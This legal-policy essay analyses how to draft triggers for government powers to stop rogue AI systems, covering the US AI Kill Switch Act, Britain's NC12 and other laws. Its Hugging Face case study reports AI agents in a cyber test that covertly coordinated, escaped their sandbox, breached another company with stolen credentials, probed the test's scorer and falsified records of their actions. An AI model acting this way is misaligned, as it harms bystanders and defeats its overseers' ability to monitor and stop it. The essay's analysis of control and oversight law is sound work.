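# Drafting the legal trigger for standing authority to act against a rogue AI system

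## What a standing authority is and why its trigger is hard to write

A standing authority is a legal power that a legislature or a president grants in advance. An official may use it without asking permission whenever stated conditions, called its trigger, are met. The alternative is case-by-case approval, where the official must first take the facts to a court or a superior and wait for an answer. American safety law contains both. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger in a workplace cannot close it, because the Secretary of Labor must first petition a district court. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator may issue its own order where a lawsuit would be impracticable, and that order can last up to sixty days. Letting the regulator act alone is quicker, but nobody else can catch its mistake before the plant shuts down.

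Here, a rogue AI system means one acting outside the control of anyone entitled to direct it. The main argument for a standing authority against such systems is that software can do a great deal of damage in the time it takes lawyers to draft a petition. Perez reports that no American law written for AI lets the government halt a system already in operation, though the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would do so if enacted.

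An official who may act at once needs conditions she can check at once, and nobody has agreed on what those conditions are. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organization RAND, found no shared framework for analyzing loss of control, where the people responsible for an AI system cannot direct or stop it, whether briefly or permanently. It also found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. A threshold set too low will cause wrongful stops, where officials act against a legitimate system, and one set too high will cause missed threats, where a rogue system keeps running because the facts never met the test.

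### Shutdown orders and direct action

A government can stop an AI system in two ways. It can issue a shutdown order, which requires a company to stop or limit its own system. Or it can take direct action, where officials themselves act against the system or the machines it runs on, for example by seizing a server or cutting its connection.

The closest American equivalent to a shutdown order was issued on June 12, 2026. As Perez recounts, the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until July 1. The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass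 was narrow and already known. Nobody claimed that either model had gone rogue, but the episode matters for drafting because an order directed only at foreign nationals ended up cutting off every user.

The closest precedent for direct action is the takedown of a botnet, a set of hijacked computers that take commands from a common source. In the Coreflood case of 2011, the US government sought a restraining order from a federal court in Connecticut. Perez notes that even with a willing judge, investigators have to detect the threat, find the infrastructure through which they can disrupt it and obtain the order, and the harm may continue while they do so.

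An official can order a shutdown only if there is someone to receive the order, whether the developer who built the model, the operator who runs it, or the host whose machines it runs on. If she cannot identify any of them, or if they refuse, she is left with direct action. That doesn't require their cooperation, but she must know where the model is running, and the machine there may belong to a host who has done nothing wrong. A company can usually restart a model after a mistaken shutdown order, but officials who wipe a server by mistake may be unable to restore the owner's data.

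### The six elements of a trigger

Whichever route a statute uses, its drafter has to settle six things.

1. The target, meaning the sort of thing that the power reaches. Perez separates a model from the program that runs it. A model asked to send an email only emits a request, and the program that holds the email account does the sending. Someone can therefore halt the system by revoking a credential or closing an account, whatever the model produces. A definition that covered only models would miss the part that is easiest to stop.
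2. The conduct. The drafter could require a completed harm, an attempt at one, or merely the breach of a boundary that the operator had set.
3. How sure the official must be that this target is engaged in that conduct. Possible standards run from bare suspicion to near certainty.
4. Who decides. A cabinet secretary is less likely to act rashly than a duty officer, and harder to reach on a Saturday night.
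5. What the official may do, from slowing a service down to destroying the data on a machine.
6. For how long. A statute needs a rule for when a particular stop lapses and who may restart the system, and a separate one for when the power itself expires. Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance and found none with a complete account of when operation may resume.

A drafter has to settle these elements together, because a change to the fifth usually forces a change to the third. Many people who would accept a two-hour suspension on weak evidence would not accept the destruction of a data center on the same evidence.

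### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

A real case involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows the difficulty. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models worked as agents, with tools that let them run commands themselves, inside isolated environments called sandboxes. They could fetch software packages through an internal store called Artifactory.

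According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, agents had been leaving notes for one another in that store since May. On July 8 they exploited a flaw in the store to reach the public internet, and on July 10 one of them found 14 exposed Hugging Face user credentials. Between July 11 and July 13, agents used such credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 production machines and download four private code repositories. They went from one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

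The dates in the table come from OpenAI's report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Who learned what | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI's responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required. | Agents had obtained administrator access to Artifactory the day before. |
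| July 5 | OpenAI found that compromise and took Artifactory offline. | Leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face over a weekend. Its staff detected and contained the intrusion early in the week that followed. | Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI had not noticed the attack. |
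| July 16 | Hugging Face told the public that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in, and that it had informed law enforcement. | Nobody outside could name the model or its operator. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had touched OpenAI's data. | OpenAI did not know that its own agents were the intruders. |
| July 19 | A new alert, on OpenAI's own network, led its staff to begin stopping ExploitGym runs. | OpenAI saw no link to Hugging Face. |
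| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside. The two firms compared evidence, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were likely responsible. | The public still did not know. |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly. | The scale of the coordination among agents came out in August. |

OpenAI first described the message board publicly on August 5, at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had also asked METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study risks from AI, to examine the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared alongside OpenAI's own on August 26. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the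 board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and concentrated on July 7 to 13. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the investigation did not cover its handling of the incident. The account of who inside OpenAI knew what, and when, therefore comes only from OpenAI and advisers it hired.

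If a standing authority had been in force that month, an official on July 16 would have had good evidence of the conduct but no clear target. Hugging Face could not tell whether the intruder ran on a hosted model with its safeguards broken or on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so the official would have had no company to send an order to. Direct action could have targeted only what was visible, and the agents had run their commands through public services, including a dataset on Hugging Face and a container belonging to a cloud company's customer. Acting against those services would have harmed bystanders, and the intrusion at Hugging Face had already ended.

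OpenAI, by contrast, controlled the target all along and could halt it. Its staff saw some of the conduct in June and judged it tolerable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. A trigger that covered any breach of a test boundary would have been met on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, if someone had told the official. The same trigger would have applied to an agent that tried on May 8 to get around its network restrictions to finish a spreadsheet task. It might also apply to many useful safety tests, which are meant to find out whether models can do such things.

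A test for bad intent could not have filtered these cases either. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

On July 19 OpenAI's staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from the company's own store, so even an owner with direct control of the system acted slowly compared with the system itself. Some of the agents active that day also ran on a different model from the one that had led the attack on Hugging Face, and they regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left behind. An order that named only the first model would have missed them. The time the shutdown took also bears on how long an order should last. OpenAI needed until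 July 25 to stop all training and inference (the running of a trained model) for the main model and its derivatives, and on July 29 it shut down one more version from the same family.

### Perez's four questions and his incident study

Perez asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a machine: what can be stopped (technical affordances), who may stop it (interruption authority), on what evidence (epistemic triggers), and whose knowledge counts (epistemic standing). His simplest case is the red button beside an escalator. Anyone may press it, the danger is visible, and a rider needs no expertise to recognize it.

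The answers get much worse for agentic AI, by which he means systems that plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. Halting such a system at one site may leave it running at another. The developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop part of it. A firm with an interest in keeping the system running holds most of the evidence, and the system may tamper with that evidence. Wijk and colleagues have already found agents falsifying the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, though only on a small scale and apparently to fool the scorer.

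A drafter is most likely to leave out the question of whose knowledge counts, because it looks like a detail of how sure the official must be. That question was decisive in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face's investigation had turned up an OpenAI hostname, and files that OpenAI had preserved contained Hugging Face credentials. Neither fact identified the culprit until the two firms talked on July 20. An official who could hear from only one firm would have been no better able to identify the culprit than that firm was.

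Perez also tried to measure how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his questions and gave the remaining 1,400 to two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, which each coded every incident without seeing the other's answers. He fixed the questions before the coding began and the rules for resolving disagreements before he applied them to the whole set. He deposited the protocol only after both models had finished coding and he had looked at their disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents, which slightly qualifies the claim that it was fixed in advance.

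He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts ordered one in 41, platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34, and a built-in technical cut-off worked in 32.

Perez examined what it would have taken to stop the system in the 972 incidents where no stop occurred. In 340, somebody could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible but lacked a necessary element, which was legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. Among agentic systems, however, technology was missing in 30 cases and authority in only 5, which weakens the argument for new legal powers that the overall totals seem to support.

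This is a problem for anyone who wants a new trigger, because a power to order a stop is worth little if nobody can carry out the order. The 506 cases cannot make up the shortfall, since they overwhelmingly involve non-agentic systems and harms such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores. The figure also depends on Perez's choice to code harms from AI-generated content on platforms as legal gaps. He accepts that another reader might class many of them as technical.

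The agentic figures are also weak. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots, and only 6 involved software agents. A Tesla that drove under a trailer in 2016 did not detect the hazard well enough to stop in time, and an official's order would not have made up for that. Such cases are little guide to agents that move between servers. Perez presents the breakdown as exploratory, and the coding of autonomy was among the least reliable parts of the study. Before he resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60% of incidents, and there is no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps.

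His numbers also imply 47 cases, which he does not discuss, in which a stop was available and nobody used it. About 32% of the 120 agentic incidents ended in a stop, which leaves 82 that did not, and 35 of those had a missing piece. The other 47 look like failures of decision. A clear trigger might have helped with some of them, if the person holding the power had heard in time. The Hugging Face case, which came too late for the May data, is more like these than like the cars, because OpenAI had the means to halt its agents in June and chose not to.

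None of this supports a general estimate of how often AI harms go unstopped, because the database contains only reported incidents, and a stop that quietly prevented a harm is less likely to be included. The database also has almost nothing on systems that resist being stopped. Perez found two examples: a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept inserting a political theme into its answers after its operators first tried to correct it.

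On balance, the study is a stronger argument against relying on a trigger alone than against having one. Perez himself wants emergency authority to order interruption at the infrastructure layer, together with a duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agentic system at each site where someone can halt it. Pairing the two seems right, because an official can order only the steps that somebody is able to take. If a statute creates the power without the duty, she will have to find out during the emergency which steps those are.

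## The triggers written into bills and laws so far

The AI Kill Switch Act would combine a power to order a stop with a duty to be able to carry one out, much as Perez recommends. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. In early October, Perez recorded that it was still with the House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection. It had one cosponsor, the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran.

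### Which systems and companies the bill covers

Lieu's office published the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in a print dated July 13. That version would give the new powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

The bill targets "covered technology", an AI system whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at the going US price for cloud computing. That price changes over time, and the bill does not specify which year's price counts. If a developer trains a model with computing worth $120 million this year and cloud prices then fall by a quarter, the same computing would cost $90 million, which is below the threshold. Cost is also a loose guide to danger, because a developer can train a small model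 to imitate a large one for far less money. The definition does not specify whether the large model's computing counts toward the small one's total.

A company is covered only if it operates the technology or a system built on it, offers the technology to outsiders through a programming interface or hosted service, and, together with its affiliates, took in at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. A start-up that spent $300 million on its first model and has yet to sell anything is not covered. On a plain reading, a company with a powerful model that only its own staff use is not covered either.

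These figures are starting points, because the Secretary must update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Each update must weigh the burden on small businesses, capabilities relevant to national security, and how developers release a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Secretary could therefore bring in smaller operators. But no rule could cover an organization that uses the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes, because the bill itself exempts it. A university laboratory that lost control of a very capable agent could therefore remain outside the Secretary's power.

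### The four kinds of covered incident

The Secretary may act only on a "covered incident". That means any of four things, provided that it happens outside red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or other structured testing:

1. Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the technology down, or interference with one.
2. Conduct by the technology that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
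3. Concealment, by the technology, of a capability, intention or action from a mechanism that monitors it or can shut it down.
4. A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's four examples of the last kind are a system acting against instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changing operating rules or safety restrictions without authorization, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights. The word "including" introduces these examples, so the definition also covers other unintended goals.

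The thresholds of ten deaths and $100 million apply only to the second kind of incident, so an official could use one of the other three without showing a minimum level of harm. For example, a customer-service agent from a large company might learn to hand out refunds because happy customers give it better ratings. Its developer did not intend that goal, so under the bill's wording, this would be a loss-of-control scenario. Officials may also have difficulty telling what goal a system is pursuing, which a later section discusses.

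The first kind is broad in a different way, since it also covers sabotage by people. An employee who ignores a lawful shutdown instruction, or a hacker who blocks it, would also trigger the power. This seems useful, because a system whose owner refuses to stop it can do as much damage as one that resists by itself.

The phrase "developer or operator" is ambiguous and needs redrafting. Suppose a fraudster rents access to a model and directs it to empty bank accounts. The fraudster, as operator, intended that goal, but the developer did not. If the definition requires only that one of them did not intend the goal, ordinary criminal misuse counts as loss of control. If one party's intent is enough to exclude a system from the definition, the fraudster's own instructions exclude this one. The drafters probably wanted neither result.

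### From the finding to the penalty

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident "has occurred". The order may then require the company to stop inference, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, or shut the technology down. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. Because the bar for some incidents is so low, this requirement provides most of the protection for legitimate systems. However, it does not address the damage that the stop itself might do. The bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rule on shutdown capability, but it does not repeat this requirement for emergency orders.

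A company that receives an order must, as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of its operation), warn operators and users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. CISA then verifies compliance by audit, inspection or forensic review. The Secretary must report to Congress on the determination and the actions ordered, but has no deadline and does not have to give the company reasons.

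The company has 48 hours to petition for reconsideration, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer, that counts as "a determination in the negative", which most naturally means that the petition fails. A company that files at the last moment could therefore have its model switched off for a week without receiving a reply. The company may also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for that court and no standard for judging the Secretary's finding. Only the company can use these procedures, so a hospital that depended on the model would have to seek a remedy some other way.

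Ordinary violations carry penalties of up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day, both after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, 25 days at the higher rate would equal a year's revenue from the technology. But the bill also excuses minor violations, and violations that result from a technical defect, if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovery. This exception is not limited to paperwork violations, so a company whose off switch failed during an emergency could argue that it broke no rule if it repaired the switch within 30 days of discovering the failure.

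### Why the Hugging Face attack may fall outside the bill

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during ExploitGym, a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that no covered incident took place. The government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the public internet. However, the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor limits to controlled environments. Wijk and colleagues' finding that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked would help OpenAI, because it ties the attack to the test.

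OpenAI also might not meet the bill's coverage tests. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* describes the models involved as experimental, and the bill counts only technology that a company offers to third parties and only revenue from "such technology". OpenAI easily meets the tests if that phrase means its AI products as a whole, but it may not if each model counts separately, since a model still under test has no customers or sales. Both readings are possible, and a company facing a shutdown order would certainly argue for the second.

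If the government won both arguments, the rest would be fairly easy. Nothing reported so far about the attack comes near ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but the agents pursued a goal that nobody at OpenAI had set, and some of them falsified records of what they had done. The order would still have come too late, because the bill gives companies 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI found the compromise of its package store on July 5. Even if the 15 days had started then, the report would not have been due until July 20, a week after the break-in ended.

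California's SB 53, a 2025 law on reporting by developers of frontier models (the most capable ones), has a narrower exclusion that a drafter could borrow. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym was not designed to test whether models would deceive OpenAI, so the exclusion would not exempt deception during that test. The break-in itself is a harder case, because the test was meant to elicit software exploitation. A better rule for break-ins would end the exclusion as soon as a system acts on a machine whose owner has not agreed to take part.

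### What the bill leaves out

Perez criticizes the bill for reacting to completed incidents instead of addressing imminent harm. This is right about the second kind of incident, where ten people must already have died, but less fair to the others, since a system can conceal its actions or pursue an unintended goal long before anyone is harmed. The real gap is that CISA can't act on a warning. If it has good evidence that a system will try to disable its monitoring tonight, it has to wait until the attempt.

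Only the emergency power has a trigger written in the past tense. This gap looks more like an oversight than a deliberate choice, because the drafters wrote forward-looking conditions elsewhere in the bill. The Secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to slow or restrict a system when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of a covered incident. Companies must also be able to suspend an account that the Secretary identifies as posing such a risk, though the bill does not oblige them to suspend it when the Secretary asks. The Secretary may also refer a violation of the Act to the Attorney General for a civil suit when it is "about to occur".

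The bill also depends on having a company to instruct. If a thief copies a model's weights, or someone downloads an open-weight model, that copy can keep running after the developer shuts down its own servers. The Secretary may consider the release of weights when revising the definitions, but no definition enables a developer to switch off a copy on someone else's machine. Perez notes that orders under the bill do not go to the firms that supply computing power, or to the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. California's SB 1047, an earlier proposal that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would in some circumstances also have required the operators of computing clusters to be able to carry out a shutdown.

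The bill also does not allow the government to act directly. If a company refuses an order, the Secretary can hold a hearing and impose a fine, or refer the case to the Attorney General, who may sue in a district court. The government would then be arguing before a judge while the system kept running, which is the situation a standing authority is meant to avoid.

The bill also does not specify how sure the Secretary must be to "determine" that an incident has occurred. It sets no end date for an order, no conditions for restarting the system, and no sunset provision for the power itself.

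### The sponsors' case and Thierer's objections

Lieu argues that because AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, the government needs clear authority and a clear process for shutting down rogue models. Five organizations endorse the bill, including the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, which campaign on risks from advanced AI. The June order against Anthropic's models supports his case for a clear process, since even a flawed statute would have required the government to identify an incident and defend that finding in court.

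Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave Reason the fullest published criticism of the bill. He doubts that the Hugging Face attack justifies it, because by most accounts the system did what it was directed to do and found weaknesses along the way. This understates what happened, since OpenAI directed its agents to solve test problems and no one directed them to enter another company's machines. But Thierer's point exposes a difficulty for any trigger that depends on goals, because the agents' goal was closely related to the one OpenAI set them.

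He also thinks it "very unlikely" that officials could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion, and far more likely that they would misuse it or cause problems nobody foresaw. The first prediction is persuasive. In the week of the attack, an official would not have known what name to put on the order, and the company would have had at least two arguments that the bill did not apply. But these problems come from poor drafting and missing information, so they are as much a reason to write a better trigger as a reason to have none.

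The prediction of misuse deserves more weight than the bill's supporters give it. Thierer warns that a mandated switch over any information technology is extremely dangerous if abused, and he raises First Amendment concerns. *Reason* cites the "internet kill switch" proposed in 2010, which its backers abandoned partly because it might have threatened speech and created a single point of failure. The present bill is narrower because each order covers one company and one technology. But three of the four incidents require no harm, and a Secretary who disliked a model's answers could probably find an unintended goal somewhere in its behavior. The court would review the case afterward, with no statutory standard of proof to apply.

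His economic objections are weaker. He compares the bill to rules that, in his view, lost America its commercial drone industry through years of approvals and paperwork. Those rules required permission to fly, but this bill does not require permission to release a model. He expects companies to do only what the law requires and stop competing on safety. That may happen, but he offers no evidence from AI. He is right that American law does not govern Chinese systems. The bill's definition of a covered company has no nationality test, so its text could cover a foreign firm with enough revenue, but an order might be hard to enforce abroad.

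*Reason* also reports concern that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. But the date of the print shows that the drafters had a full text by July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part, so the incident may explain the attention the bill received but not its contents.

### Britain's new clause NC12

Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed a different design in new clause 12 (NC12) to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill. ControlAI worked with him on the proposal, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs sponsored it.

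The clause in the UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) would let ministers write regulations giving the Secretary of State the power to order the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems that those centers use or deploy. The power would not exist until ministers wrote the regulations, and they could choose not to.

An "AI security or operational emergency" exists where the Secretary of State has reasonable grounds to believe three things:

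- Something has compromised the security or operation of at least one relevant network or information system.
- The use or operation of an AI system in a data center caused or contributed to the compromise, whether the system acted autonomously or not.
- The compromise carries a reasonable likelihood of catastrophe, meaning large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security or defense, or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

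NC12 states a standard of proof, which the American bill does not. The compromise must already exist, but the catastrophe need only be reasonably likely. The minister has to determine what has gone wrong, whether AI contributed, and how bad it could get, and she can do all three using evidence about networks. She does not have to establish the system's goals or who had lost control of it.

The drawback is that the clause does not single out rogue systems. A gang that used a hosted model to disable hospital computers across the country would meet its terms, even though the model did exactly what the gang asked. This may not matter much to a government that wants the attack to end, but it matters more to the model's other users, who would lose a system that was working properly. The clause does not require an order to be proportionate or the minister to try a smaller measure first, and unlike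 the American bill, it does not include the option of suspending one account.

NC12 has no test of computing cost or revenue. It covers only AI that is "used or deployed", which means made available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to those who run essential services. An unreleased model that escaped from its developer's own test would not obviously qualify. A British version of the Hugging Face attack might therefore fall outside NC12 as well, and would probably fail the catastrophe test.

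Unlike the American bill, the clause provides for direct action. Regulations could let the Secretary of State, or a person she designates, close premises, turn systems off and take any other necessary action. They could act only on a reasonable belief that someone has committed, is committing or may be about to commit an offense under the clause. The offense is breaching the preparatory duties that the regulations impose, such as installing the necessary equipment, keeping a secure channel to the minister and holding regular exercises. The clause itself does not make it an offense to disobey a shutdown order. The regulations could probably fill this gap, but a drafter should not leave the central duty to them.

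The route to court has a similar flaw, because the operator's express rights arise only after direct action, not after the shutdown order that comes before it. An operator who resists the order therefore gets an express remedy, while one who obeys at once would have to rely on ordinary judicial review. After direct action, the operator must receive written reasons and notice of its right to apply to the High Court, which may confirm, vary or cancel the requirements and award compensation. The American bill has no provision on compensation.

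The Secretary of State would have to report each order to Parliament within seven days and take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in both Houses. NC12 also requires the regulations to set out what an operator must do before resuming, including an incident report and measures to prevent a repetition. That is more than the American bill provides on restarting, although NC12 does not name anyone to certify that the operator has met these requirements.

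The clause lists systems that can escape human oversight among the subjects for a six-monthly report to Parliament. This list plays no part in the trigger, so ControlAI overstates the clause's effect when it suggests that it could be the first law anywhere to define superintelligence.

### What happened to NC12 in Parliament

The House of Commons debated the bill on June 16, 2026. Members discussed NC12 as part of a group of proposals, and Sobel spoke in the debate, but the House never voted on NC12. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records three votes, on a digital sovereignty strategy, a register of hostile states and sharing information with countries that lack fair trials. All three amendments failed, and the bill passed its third reading without a vote.

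Another speaker, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, warned that decisions by a foreign government could derail Britain's digital plans, and cited the American order on Claude Fable 5 from four days earlier. Her remarks appear in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a copy of the official transcript. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed emergency powers for ministers but argued that Britain's reliance on foreign suppliers already gives other countries a kill switch of their own.

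Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron brought the proposal back in the House of Lords over the summer. Their version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), no longer requires a data center to have deployed the AI system. It covers any system "deployed on a substantial scale" and places duties on AI providers as well as data center operators. Including providers is an improvement because they can often stop one model where a data center could only cut power to everything. Breach of the duties would carry up to two years in prison.

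The redraft introduced a numbering error. The new paragraph on prison terms became subsection (6) and pushed the direct-action powers into subsection (7), but the safeguards still refer to powers under subsection (6). Taken literally, this means the duty to give reasons and to mention the High Court now applies to the paragraph on prison terms. A court would probably read the clause as intended, but the error affects the safeguards against mistaken action, and someone facing a shutdown should not have to litigate a numbering error first.

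According to *ITPro*, Clement-Jones described the powers as a "vital safety net" that would halt a runaway AI system before it could compromise critical national infrastructure. But his clause still requires an existing compromise, so a minister could act when one infrastructure system had been compromised and others were at risk, but not on a warning alone.

A later list of amendments, UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), begins at clause 37. The last-resort clause was to be inserted after clause 29, so the committee had apparently passed that point. The published lists do not show whether peers accepted the clause, rejected it or let its sponsors withdraw it. Acceptance seems unlikely, because Grand Committee does not hold votes and a single objection blocks an amendment there.

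In the same list, the government proposed its own power, which would let the Secretary of State direct certain organizations to stop using, disable or modify a supplier's goods or services. The minister would have to consider that a risk to national security "arises or could arise" from their use, and that the direction is necessary and proportionate. The proposal does not mention AI, but a hosted model is plausibly a service. The trigger is far easier to meet than the one in NC12 because it requires neither a compromise nor a prospect of catastrophe. The direction would stop only the customer's use of the model, which would keep running for everyone else.

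Kidron also proposed requiring companies to show the government's AI Security Institute, before release, that certain AI services cannot evade shutdown, replicate themselves or cross other "red lines". This would remove the need for an emergency finding, but companies would have to prove that a capability is absent, which no test can do conclusively.

### Laws and orders already in place

Few enacted instruments contain anything like these triggers. Of the forty that Perez surveyed, seven contain a binding stopping requirement, meaning a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a duty to build in the capacity to halt. The seven are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean statutes and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The table compares those closest to these triggers with the American instruments that have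 no stopping power.

| Instrument | Condition | Who judges whether it holds | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A critical safety incident, including deception that defeats monitoring and materially raises catastrophic risk | The developer | A report to a state office, with no power to stop the model |
| EU AI Act, rule for companies using high-risk systems | Reason to consider that use according to the instructions may present a risk | The company using the system | It suspends its own use and informs the supplier and the authority |
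| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | A need to prevent imminent harm to life or body | The head of any central administrative agency | The recipient must activate an emergency shutdown unless it has good cause to refuse |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | A serious incident, where action is necessary | The competent state agency | Temporary suspension, recall or reassessment |
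| China, measures on human-like AI services (2026) | Discovery of a major security threat | The provider | It limits or stops the service and keeps the records |
| US Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | None | Nobody | Voluntary government access to models before release |

The figure of seven overstates the law's reach, because only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean statutes provide for stopping a system in operation. The EU Act gives that power to private parties, so officials can order a running system to halt only in Vietnam and Korea. California's entry only requires a provider to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer carry the required disclosure label.

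In another way, the count is too strict, because Perez excluded laws governing older activities in which AI is now used. For example, the count omits a Texas statute that requires the state to suspend or restrict an automated vehicle's authorization when the vehicle is unsafe. It also omits general powers such as export controls.

Two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, require the developer to tell an authority with jurisdiction within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would allow 15 days for the report to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the only official who could order a stop. Perez observes that neither state law explains what the recipient of a report should do with it.

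The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button that halts them in a safe state. The system's user assigns a human overseer who can press it, but no public authority may. Public authorities have slower powers over the market. They can require a company to withdraw or recall a system, and the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even the deadlines for reporting serious incidents run from two to fifteen days. A company's duty to suspend its use of a system could take effect much faster, but the company must first notice a risk in a product it cannot inspect, relying on the supplier's instructions.

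Executive Order 14409 has no trigger. It directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a frontier model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The same section expressly declines to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Another section directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but prosecution can happen only after the crime. The order also divides security tasks among several officials and names no lead. A president who wanted standing authority would have to issue a different order or ask Congress for a statute.

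Korea's 2020 provision comes closest to what an official would need in an emergency. It is short, it covers harm that has not yet happened, and it does not require a company to admit a problem first. But any agency head may invoke it against a developer, a provider or a user, so it does not settle who should act first or which recipient should carry out the stop. The science minister can only recommend that companies install the shutdown function, and a newer Korean law funds research into how it might work. An official may therefore have the authority to demand a shutdown from a company that has no way to perform one.

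## What "unauthorized" can mean

Two of the AI Kill Switch Act's examples of loss of control, changing safety restrictions and gaining access to the system's own weights, count only if they are unauthorized. A drafter who uses "unauthorized" has to decide whose permission is missing. It could be the developer's or operator's, the computer owner's, or the state's, given through a license or registration. The word could also mean that nobody is left who could give permission. These four meanings overlap, but each covers a different set of systems and needs different evidence.

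### Acting against instructions

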